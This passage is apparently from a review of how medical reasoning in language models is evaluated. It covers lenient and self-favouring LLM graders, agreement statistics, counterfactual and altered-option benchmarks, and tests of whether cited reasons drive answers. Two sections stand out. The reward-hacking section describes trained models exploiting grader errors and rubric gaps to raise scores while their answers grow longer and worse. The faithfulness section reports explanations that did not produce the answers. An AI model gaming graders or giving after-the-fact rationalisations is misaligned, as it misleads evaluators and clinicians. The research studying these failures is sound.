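| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
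| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |

In one case, a five-day-old boy had been vomiting since birth because of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT considered that diagnosis but chose duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. The clinicians scored the model's diagnosis 0, and the model graders scored it 1.

The abstract describes the 142 answers as "clinically incorrect", but the set includes every answer that scored 0.25 or less on at least one of the seven qualities, so some may have had the right diagnosis and a poor differential. The set also omits at least 44 of the 186 wrong diagnoses that the two models made, presumably because the raters gave those partial credit.

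GPT-4o-mini's error rate depended on the quality it was grading. It passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning. It had the correct diagnosis for comparison but no reference for differential reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B passed 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses even though it also had the correct diagnosis.

All four graders were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and three had only about eight billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The paper also gives no matching rate for good answers. A grader that failed every answer would score a perfect 0% on this test, so the test can reveal leniency but cannot show that a stricter grader is more accurate.

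HuatuoGPT and GPT-4o-mini both scored their own answers higher than the other graders did. HuatuoGPT gave its own answers an average of 0.882, compared with 0.786 from the others, and GPT-4o-mini gave its own 0.907, compared with 0.856. Ajmal M. and colleagues interpret both gaps as bias towards a model's own work. HuatuoGPT's gap may just reflect lenient grading, since it passed every failed answer. That explanation fits GPT-4o-mini less well, because it was the strictest of the four on failed answers.

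A better test would also measure how generously each grader scores the other model's answers, and subtract that. If HuatuoGPT also scored GPT-4o-mini's answers 0.096 higher than the other graders did, it would have shown no preference for its own. Self-preference matters for studies such as OncoRounds, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored its own reasoning traces as well as its competitors'.

### Graders with an expert's reasoning to compare

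GPT-4o-mini did much better as a grader in MedThink-Bench, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of 500 difficult medical questions. Medical experts wrote the steps that lead to each answer. The grader receives the question, a model's whole explanation and one expert step at a time, and decides whether the explanation supports that step. The score is the share of expert steps that the grader judges to be supported, which is another form of recall.

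Zhou and colleagues compared this method with one that gave GPT-4o-mini the correct answer but no expert steps, so the model had to identify the steps the question required. Experts also scored the explanations of all 12 tested models.

| | With expert steps | Without expert steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the experts' scores | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Agreement with the experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's tau, where 1 is identical) | 0.88 | 0.06 |
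| Range of the models' average scores | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Without the expert steps, the grader gave every model similarly high scores. This fits the CLExEval breakdown, where the same grader was fairly strict about the diagnosis, for which it had a reference, but passed nearly every poor differential. The two studies suggest that a small grader can check whether a specified step is present but cannot reliably judge an argument unaided.

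The expert steps did not make the weakest graders reliable. Larger models gave Llama-3.3-70B's explanations average scores of 0.52 to 0.55, while three Llama models with eight billion parameters or fewer gave the same explanations 0.70 to 0.89.

Two features of the study may have made it easier for the grader and the experts to agree. First, the experts may have done the same task as the grader. According to one passage of the paper, they decided which steps each question requires, but according to another, they checked for steps already written down, as the grader did. Second, both the experts and the grader ignored false statements as long as the required steps were present. In one case, the grader wrongly credited a line of thought that the model had raised tentatively and later rejected.

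### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

A high correlation means the grader and the experts tend to give higher scores to the same answers, though the grader may be more generous throughout. Another common measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which they match. It can be high simply because nearly all the answers deserve the same verdict.

Suppose physicians pass 90 of 100 answers and fail 10. One grader passes all 100. Another catches six of the 10 bad answers but also fails some of the good ones.

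| | Passes everything | Catches some failures |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 90 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| Bad answers failed | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 80.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.49 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them passes an answer:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

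The second grader's kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49. The first grader's scores provide no information about quality, and its kappa is 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured raw agreement and kappa for 21 graders on general, non-medical tasks. The graders included models released as late as March 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, every grader's raw agreement exceeded its kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51.

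Chance agreement probably explains less than half of that gap. If the two answers in a pair win equally often, chance agreement is 0.5, and a raw agreement of 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because Norman and colleagues excluded pairs that people had called ties from raw agreement but apparently included them in kappa. On RewardBench, where each pair has a designated winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa was 0.90, about what correcting its raw agreement of 0.96 for chance would give.

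The audit also found large differences between graders. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.33 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a grader validated on one task may do poorly on another. Consistency across repeated tests does not rule out bias, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time but tended to favour an answer because of its position in the pair.

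Language models used as medical graders sometimes agree well with experts, even after correction for chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 in the ten studies that reported it. One study had a raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites raw agreement of 0.68 to 0.99 between open models and people on the safety of medical answers. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the answers were unsafe.

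An overall agreement figure can also hide poor performance on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested graders on replies to users with signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three graders had a kappa of 0.74 with the clinicians' consensus, no better than the best single grader's 0.75. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether the reply embellished, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result by Williams and colleagues, in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

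Agreement with physicians also does not correct the faults of a weak scale. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a model grader's scores for clinical notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.86 on the IDEA scale, higher than on the other scales used. A grader that reproduces physicians' scores on such a scale also reproduces its faults, such as R-IDEA's tolerance of mistaken arguments.

### What training against a grader reveals

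A grader may seem accurate on ordinary answers but have faults that few of those answers expose, and reinforcement learning can find them. A model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This reinforces anything that raises the score, including what a physician would consider a fault in the answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions, each with a rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in one run, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, graded them in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the resulting answers but had no influence on the training.

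Such training can go wrong in two ways. The grader may make an error and credit a criterion that the answer does not meet. Or the rubric may have a gap, so that answers get worse in ways it does not cover even though the grader applies every criterion correctly.

To measure grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated, every 25 training steps, the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The share rose similarly for larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, when GPT-4o-mini was the grader.

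These percentages cover only new credits. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria. The share of new credits that are mistaken would also rise if real improvements became rarer while the number of mistakes stayed the same. But the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36 while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising, which suggests that the answers stopped improving.

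The two graders had differed much less before a model trained against them. Mahmoud and colleagues tested each grader on a separate, fixed set of answers that medical experts had marked, measuring how well it identified both passes and fails, with 100 as a perfect score. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, about the same as the panel members.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their medical and science runs into three kinds of error. They describe the errors without medical content, so the clinical examples here are illustrations.

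- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The rubric requires the answer to recommend coeliac antibodies and to tell the patient to keep eating gluten until the test. The answer recommends only the test, and the grader credits both.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The rubric requires a statement that a heart attack can occur without chest pain. The answer recommends a heart tracing for a patient without pain, and the grader infers the missing statement.
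- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The rubric requires a test of the patient's iron stores. The answer recommends a blood count to look for anaemia, and the grader accepts this as the same thing.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, in almost the same proportions. All three types would also raise a recall score, because each counts reasons that the graded model never gave.

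Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of grader bias by adding a known bias to a grader. In one medical run, the grader gave a bonus to answers that contained self-praise. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Its score rose to 47.4 after training without the added bias but fell to 36.1 after training with it. A bonus for a particular format, however, did not lead to exploitation in the medical setting, perhaps because the model rarely produced that format by chance.

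**How HealthBench adds up points.** HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Criteria for desirable content have positive points and criteria for undesirable content have negative ones:

score = (sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever. The rubric gives ten points for advising urgent care, five for asking the baby's age and five for explaining how to take a temperature, and deducts eight for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for feverish children. An answer that does all four scores (20 − 8)/20, or 60%, while one that only advises urgent care scores 10/20, or 50%. The numbers are invented, but the formula does let useful additions offset a dangerous recommendation. The Grey Matters rubric has no penalties, so recommending aspirin would not lower the score at all.

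Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench as an outside check on 1,000 conversations. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The stronger grader therefore produced a real improvement on HealthBench, although HealthBench also relies on a rubric.

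### When the rubric itself is incomplete

The panel of three models then compared answers from the original model with answers from the model trained under GPT-OSS-120B. It chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel's ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

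| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for including something, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As a model's answers met more presence-based criteria, they tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

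The instructions for the comparison without rubrics probably increased the preference for the original model. They asked for a separate conciseness score and told the panel to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. No physicians compared the two sets of answers.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on penalties. There the two methods gave opposite winners in favour of the rubric on 33% of the questions with a clear result under both, compared with 70% for the training rubrics. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. These results are consistent with penalties helping, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

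*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and proposed a different cause. It measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed criteria and appropriateness with a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

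The paper attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets easy criteria compensate for a missed decision. Its researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the training score changed. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all.

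They then retrained the model with the same criteria, word for word, but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's level. Limiting answer length during training raised it only to 27.1. They conclude that length was not the cause, but the length-limited answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may have had some effect.

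The full remedy, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The model trained with it scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. Most of the improvement in appropriateness therefore came from grouping alone, which supports the paper's explanation over one based only on missing penalties. Appropriateness was still 17 points lower than before training. Points from different groups still add up, and answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. A language model assigned all of these scores, and the paper reports no clinical trial of the answers.

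## Experiments that change the case

Researchers can test a model's reasoning without grading its written explanation by editing the case and checking whether the diagnosis changes. If the model uses the decisive evidence, changing that evidence should change its diagnosis, and changing irrelevant details should not.

The case of the young woman with chronic diarrhoea, anaemia and late first menstruation can be edited to give her normal blood results, a typical age at first menstruation and cramps that ease when she opens her bowels. Irritable bowel syndrome is then more likely than coeliac disease, and a model that still diagnoses coeliac disease has not used those findings properly. If the edit only moves her to another town, the diagnosis should stay the same. A good test includes both kinds of edit, because a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would pass a test made up only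 of irrelevant changes.

Editing a case so that a different diagnosis becomes correct is more informative than deleting clues from it. When Ajmal M. and colleagues removed the strongest clues from rare cases, nobody knew whether the remaining evidence was enough for a diagnosis.

When removing a detail changes a model's answer, the change is a fault only if the detail should not have mattered, and deciding that takes clinical judgement. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes cases in which the family history mentioned myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. Removing that mention greatly weakened two models' preference for the diagnosis, although a Qwen model still ranked it first, while BioMistral switched to another disease. Removing skin findings also weakened the preference for lupus, but a rash is real evidence of that disease.

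### Replacing the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options but not the patient descriptions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing examination, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the edited questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. They told six models from 2024 and early 2025 to reason step by step and answer both versions of each question.

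| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the article's table. In the text, the three middle drops belong to different models than in the table, but in both, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least.

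Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do equally well on each. They take the drops in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching.

However, the new version also changes the task. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reprints a MedQA question about a newborn whose forefoot turns inward but straightens when someone tickles it. The correct answer is reassurance, and the other options are a brace and two operations. In the original, a test-taker only needs to know that reassurance is the best of the four. Without that option, the test-taker has to reject all three treatments outright, and someone who thinks a brace is unnecessary but defensible might choose it. The clinician's check suggests this problem is common, since 32 of the 100 edited questions failed it. No physicians or students took the edited test,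 so nobody knows how far their scores would have fallen.

### Pattern matching or an unfamiliar format?

Cocchieri and colleagues made the same replacement with somewhat newer models and also asked the questions without answer options. The table gives their results on 1,259 MedQA questions.

| Model | Original options | No options | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 90.1% | 72.4% |
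| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 88.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 83.1% | 41.7% |

Llama-3.3-70B answered 83.1% of the questions correctly without options, but only 41.7% when the correct choice was "None of the provided options". It therefore picked a wrong option on at least 41% of the questions despite answering them correctly without options. For GPT-5-mini, that figure is at least about 18%. A likely cause is a habit, learned from exams, of assuming that one of the listed answers must be right. These errors can't come from needing to recognise the correct option, because the models answered the same questions correctly without seeing any options.

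The altered questions may also contain more faults than Bedi and colleagues' set. Cocchieri and colleagues filtered out questions that make no sense without their answer options, but this removed only 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. In Bedi and colleagues' study, a clinician rejected a third of the questions. If a clinician would have rejected the same share of the questions left after Cocchieri and colleagues' filter, many of the answers marked wrong were defensible.

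The scores without options are also open to question. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that twelve models' mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the researchers removed the options from 2,576 questions, including some from MedQA. It also reports that small models scored closer to large ones when options were given. Cocchieri and colleagues, by contrast, found that small models often did better without options. Llama-3-8B, for example, rose from 61.4% to 72.2%. They rewrote each question to stand alone and used a model to match each free answer to the closest option. This matching may have favored vague answers. But people who checked 300 of the matches agreed with 95.5%, so lenient matching is unlikely to explain the whole 41-point gap for Llama-3.3-70B.

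The drops in accuracy therefore show that the models do badly when the list omits the correct answer. They are weaker evidence that the models never reasoned about the patient. Poor performance on such lists could still matter in practice, for instance when a referral letter suggests three diagnoses and all are wrong.

Harmless edits had little effect on the accuracy of the best model, GPT-5-mini. It scored 94.5% when the correct answer always came last and 93.1% when the options had no letters.

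**Answering without the question.** Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the question and showed only the four options. GPT-5-mini still answered 44.1% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Given the options for the newborn's foot, it guessed that the question was about either clubfoot or a milder deformity that resolves by itself, and chose reassurance. The researchers had told the model in the prompt that it was trained on the data set and should try to recall the answer, so memory may have contributed.

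This result gives a rough minimum for how often unsound reasoning succeeds on such a test. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 95% of the time, unsound reasoning succeeds 44% of the time, and an observer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the model's reasoning being sound. One correct answer then raises that probability to 0.68. Shortcuts that also use the question would succeed more often, so the true probability is lower than 0.68.

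*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found a similar shortcut in questions about medical images. GPT-5 answered 37.7% of the questions correctly without the image. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy fell to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. When GPT-5 had the image, replacing wrong options raised its accuracy.

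Newer models score so highly on the original questions that they are hard to compare. On Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard that no longer adds models, the top three scores in April 2026 were all above 96%.

### Two versions of the same patient

Changing the patient's details avoids the problem of unfamiliar options. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 217 counterfactual pairs of cases about mothers and children. Three clinicians wrote each case in the words of a patient or parent. They changed as few details as they could to make a different diagnosis correct, for example by replacing a symptom, making it more severe or altering when it began. The models received the two versions separately and named a diagnosis for each. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the answers with the reference diagnoses.

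The benchmark has three scores:

- Base accuracy = base cases correct / all pairs
- Bias Trap Rate = pairs with only the base case correct / pairs with the base case correct
- Robust accuracy = pairs with both cases correct / all pairs

*MamaReason*, a later paper from the same organisation, reports scores for a model the researchers adapted from Google's Gemma 4 31B. The model got both versions right in 138 of the 217 pairs, so its robust accuracy was 63.6%. It solved the base case in 180 pairs but failed on the changed case in 42 of those, so its Bias Trap Rate was 23.3%.

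| Model | Base accuracy | Bias Trap Rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o with added retrieval | 77.0% | 35.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
| MamaReason | 82.9% | 23.3% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with added retrieval | 81.6% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

The retrieval system looked up reference material for each detail of the case that its first search had missed. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only the changed case in 36 pairs, down from 46.

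GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 differ by less than two points in base accuracy but by 12 in robust accuracy, so the pairs reveal a difference that the base cases alone do not. Adewuyi and colleagues attribute failures to "diagnostic fixation", which they define as repeating the base diagnosis after the evidence has changed. But their Bias Trap Rate counts any wrong answer on the changed case, including a diagnosis that fits neither version, so fixation may not explain the gap between the two models.

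The rate also depends on how hard the changed cases are. Adewuyi and colleagues published the full breakdown for GPT-4o with added retrieval:

| | Changed case correct | Changed case wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base case correct | 107 | 60 |
| Base case wrong | 32 | 18 |

GPT-4o diagnosed the changed case correctly in 64.1% of the pairs whose base case it had solved (107 of 167) and in 64.0% of the others (32 of 50). Its Bias Trap Rate, the share of solved base cases whose changed version it got wrong, is therefore the same as its error rate on all the changed cases, 35.9%. The changed cases were harder for it than the base cases, of which it solved 77.0%. Fixation could still explain some failures. Fixation would make the model more likely to fail one version if it solved the other, while a familiar topic would make both versions easier, and these effects could cancel out in a way that the rate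 alone would not reveal.

A failure also doesn't show which finding the model neglected. The clinicians tried to change as little as possible, but *MamaReason* notes that a pair can differ in several observations.

### Counting only repeated diagnoses

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair consists of a control case and an altered version with a different correct diagnosis. The paper introduced the Bias Trap Rate, the share of correctly diagnosed control cases in which the model repeats its diagnosis for the altered version. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the control cases correctly. In 51.9% of those pairs it repeated the diagnosis for the altered version, in 29% it switched to the correct one, and in the remaining 19% it gave another wrong answer. The Bias Trap Rate was 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

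This is more direct evidence that models stick to a diagnosis, but the choice of cases makes it harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues kept only patients for whom the source data gave the correct diagnosis and its closest rival probabilities less than half a percentage point apart. A sound reasoner could have named either disease for the control case, which may partly explain the low accuracy there. A language model then replaced the distinguishing findings with ones typical of the rival. If it left other details that favoured the original disease, the altered case could remain ambiguous.

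Two checks make it less likely that many of the altered cases are ambiguous. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found that 96.1% met all their criteria. At least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also had to agree that each altered case pointed to the rival diagnosis. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often failed to reach the new diagnosis themselves, although the three models could evidently accept it when it was proposed. But judging a proposed answer is easier than finding one, and the study compared only AI systems. Having physicians diagnose the altered cases without seeing the labels would show how many of the cases have a clear answer.

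Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models develop stronger expectations and so become more likely to overlook contrary evidence. On MamaBench, however, the models with the highest base accuracy had lower Bias Trap Rates. The two benchmarks select cases and count errors differently, so neither establishes how the problem changes as models improve.

### When a low score reflects an unfinished answer

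MamaReason's robust accuracy rose from 45.2% to 63.6% when the researchers made it finish its answers. The model had up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its thinking text and a diagnosis in a fixed format. In 94 of the 434 cases it produced no usable answer, usually because it reached the limit before finishing the thinking text. The software then closed the thinking text and requested the diagnosis, allowing 512 more tokens. The number of pairs with both cases correct rose from 98 to 138.

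Most of the missing diagnoses were already in the unfinished text. A program that searched for phrases such as "let's go with" found a stated diagnosis in 75 of the 94 cases, and the completed answer matched it in 67 of those. Without any further writing from the model, these stated diagnoses recovered 30 of the 40 additional pairs and gave a robust accuracy of 59.4%.

The model's diagnosis sometimes changed as it finished its answer. In one case, it had settled on juvenile arthritis but then correctly answered osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. In another, the text correctly attributed heavy bleeding after birth to a clotting disorder, but the final answer mentioned only the bleeding and lost its credit.

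Whether thinking appeared to help depended on how the researchers handled unfinished answers. The model's robust accuracy was 53.5% when it answered without thinking first. Thinking appeared to lower this by eight points if unfinished answers counted as wrong, but to raise it by ten once the model had completed them. A paired score is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how many answers were missing.

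### How far should a new finding shift a diagnosis?

The paired cases test whether a diagnosis changes from one disease to another. Much clinical evidence only makes a disease somewhat more or less likely. Medical educators use the script concordance test to assess the skill of weighing such evidence. As *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains, the test-taker reads a vignette and a hypothesis, receives a new piece of information, and rates its effect on the hypothesis. The scale often runs from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). The score depends on agreement with a panel of experts.

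Suppose the hypothesis is that the young woman with diarrhoea has coeliac disease, and the new finding is that she often gets mouth ulcers, which occur in both coeliac disease and Crohn's disease. Of ten experts, six choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. Under the usual scoring method, the most popular rating earns one point and the others earn credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose them. A test-taker therefore gets 1 point for +1, 0.5 (3/6) for 0 and about 0.17 (1/6) for +2.

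In *Assessment of large language models in clinical reasoning* (2025), McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 such items from ten existing collections and compared the results with those of students, residents and attending physicians. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models, even those designed to reason, scored much lower on these items than they do on multiple-choice examinations. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence and suggest that training models to reason step by step may lead them to commit to an answer too early.

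The gap between the two kinds of test is hard to interpret because an expert who holds a minority view also loses points on a script concordance test. The pattern of extreme ratings is more informative, but a model could produce it in two ways. It may overestimate what a finding implies, or it may estimate the change correctly but use "much more likely" for smaller changes than physicians do. The scale doesn't define whether a rise from 20% to 50% is +1 or +2. Asking for a probability before and after each finding would distinguish between these explanations.

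### Emergency cases, one finding at a time

Mehandru and colleagues built a similar test, with 194 cases and 787 items, from the notes of real emergency patients. Each case begins with three to five possible diagnoses. At each step, the model receives new evidence, rates its effect on a diagnosis from −2 to +2 and ranks the list again. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

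A weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones, measured the models' agreement with the physicians' consensus. When the physicians chose +2, it penalised an answer of +1 a quarter as much as an answer of −2. Scores ranged from 0.54 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to 0.69 for OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-5.2 did no better with extended thinking than without it.

GPT-5.2 with extended thinking ranked the correct diagnosis first in 70.1% of cases by the last step. In one published example, it reached the right diagnosis even though some of its earlier ratings moved in the wrong direction. A test that scored only the final diagnosis would have missed those errors.

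The models' ratings and rankings were usually consistent with each other. Whenever GPT-5.2 without extended thinking rated a diagnosis as more or less likely, it also moved that diagnosis up or down in its ranking to match. A model can be consistent in this way and still misjudge the evidence.

When Mehandru and colleagues added physicians' explanations of all the evidence so far, the score of GPT-5.2 with extended thinking rose from 70.1% to 88.1%. They suggest that the models lack a way to structure and update their beliefs more than they lack medical knowledge. But some explanations partly reveal the answer. In one, a physician wrote that abdominal tenderness makes a blood clot in the lung "the least likely diagnosis". Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may have helped by directing the models' attention to the important diagnoses.

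### Experts who disagree

Both kinds of test rely on physicians' opinions about how much a finding matters, and those opinions vary. In the study by Mehandru and colleagues, the first two physicians differed on 47.4% of ratings. A third physician settled those, and the result became the reference answer.

This limits how high a score can reasonably be. If the third physician always sided with one of the other two, each of those two would match the reference on an average of 52.6% + 47.4%/2, or about 76% of items. A model as good as these physicians would thus appear to be wrong about a quarter of the time, and probably more often, because the two physicians helped to set the reference and the model did not.

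The weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less, and many of the disagreements may be only one point apart. However, Mehandru and colleagues report no weighted kappa between the physicians, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 0.54 to 0.69. They do report how well the two physicians agreed on the final ranking of the diagnoses. The physicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, while the best model's had a correlation of 0.63 with the consensus. The comparison is imperfect because only the second figure involves a consensus, but it suggests that the models had room to improve.

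Scoring against a whole panel handles disagreement better than a single reference answer because it gives partial credit for a minority view, but it still treats popularity as a measure of correctness. This can fail badly for probability estimates. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, practitioners greatly overestimated the probability of disease after a positive heart test, so panel scoring would have rewarded answers that made the same mistake. For common tests with known accuracy, researchers could calculate the correct change in probability with Bayes' rule and use the panel only where no accuracy figures exist.

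### Shortcuts that would still work

A model that correctly diagnoses both versions of a case must be responding to something that differs between them, so it is not simply naming the usual disease for a familiar complaint. However, it may still not have weighed the rest of the case. If the changed version contains one finding that textbooks link to a single disease, the model can match that finding to the disease and ignore everything else. This is easier when the versions differ in several findings, because any one of them may be enough.

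Script concordance items have a similar weakness. A model may know that mouth ulcers are associated with coeliac disease and choose +1 without using anything else about the patient. Researchers could check for this by removing the vignette and leaving only the hypothesis and the new finding, much as Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question and kept the options. A model could also raise its score by avoiding −2 and +2, which might correct the pattern McCoy and colleagues found without improving how the model judges evidence.

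Passing these tests would be good evidence that a model's diagnoses depend on the relevant findings, especially if irrelevant edits left the diagnoses unchanged. It would be little evidence that the model's explanations are accurate, since a model can change its diagnosis because of one finding and cite another in its explanation. To test the explanation, researchers have to remove the findings it cites.

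## Experiments on whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Two studies from 2026 removed findings that a model had cited and checked whether its answer changed. Such experiments are rare in medicine. Jiang and colleagues found only one when they reviewed ways of evaluating clinical reasoning, and they considered faithfulness the weakest part of the field.

### Removing the evidence a model cites

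In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. The models gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each quoting the question exactly. One question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, who has Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. A model might quote the silver hair in one step and the infections in another. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

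Only about 10% of the redactions changed a model's answer. Accuracy, which had been between 86% and 92%, fell by one to five percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often wrote their reasons to fit an answer they had reached in some other way.

They also state that redactions improved answers more often than they harmed them. This can't be true of the number of answers, because accuracy fell for all three models. The statement compares the share of wrong answers that redactions corrected with the share of correct answers they spoiled. GPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and eight wrongly. The published figures imply that redactions spoiled about 5% of the correct answers, which is four or five questions, and corrected about a third of the wrong ones, which is two or three.

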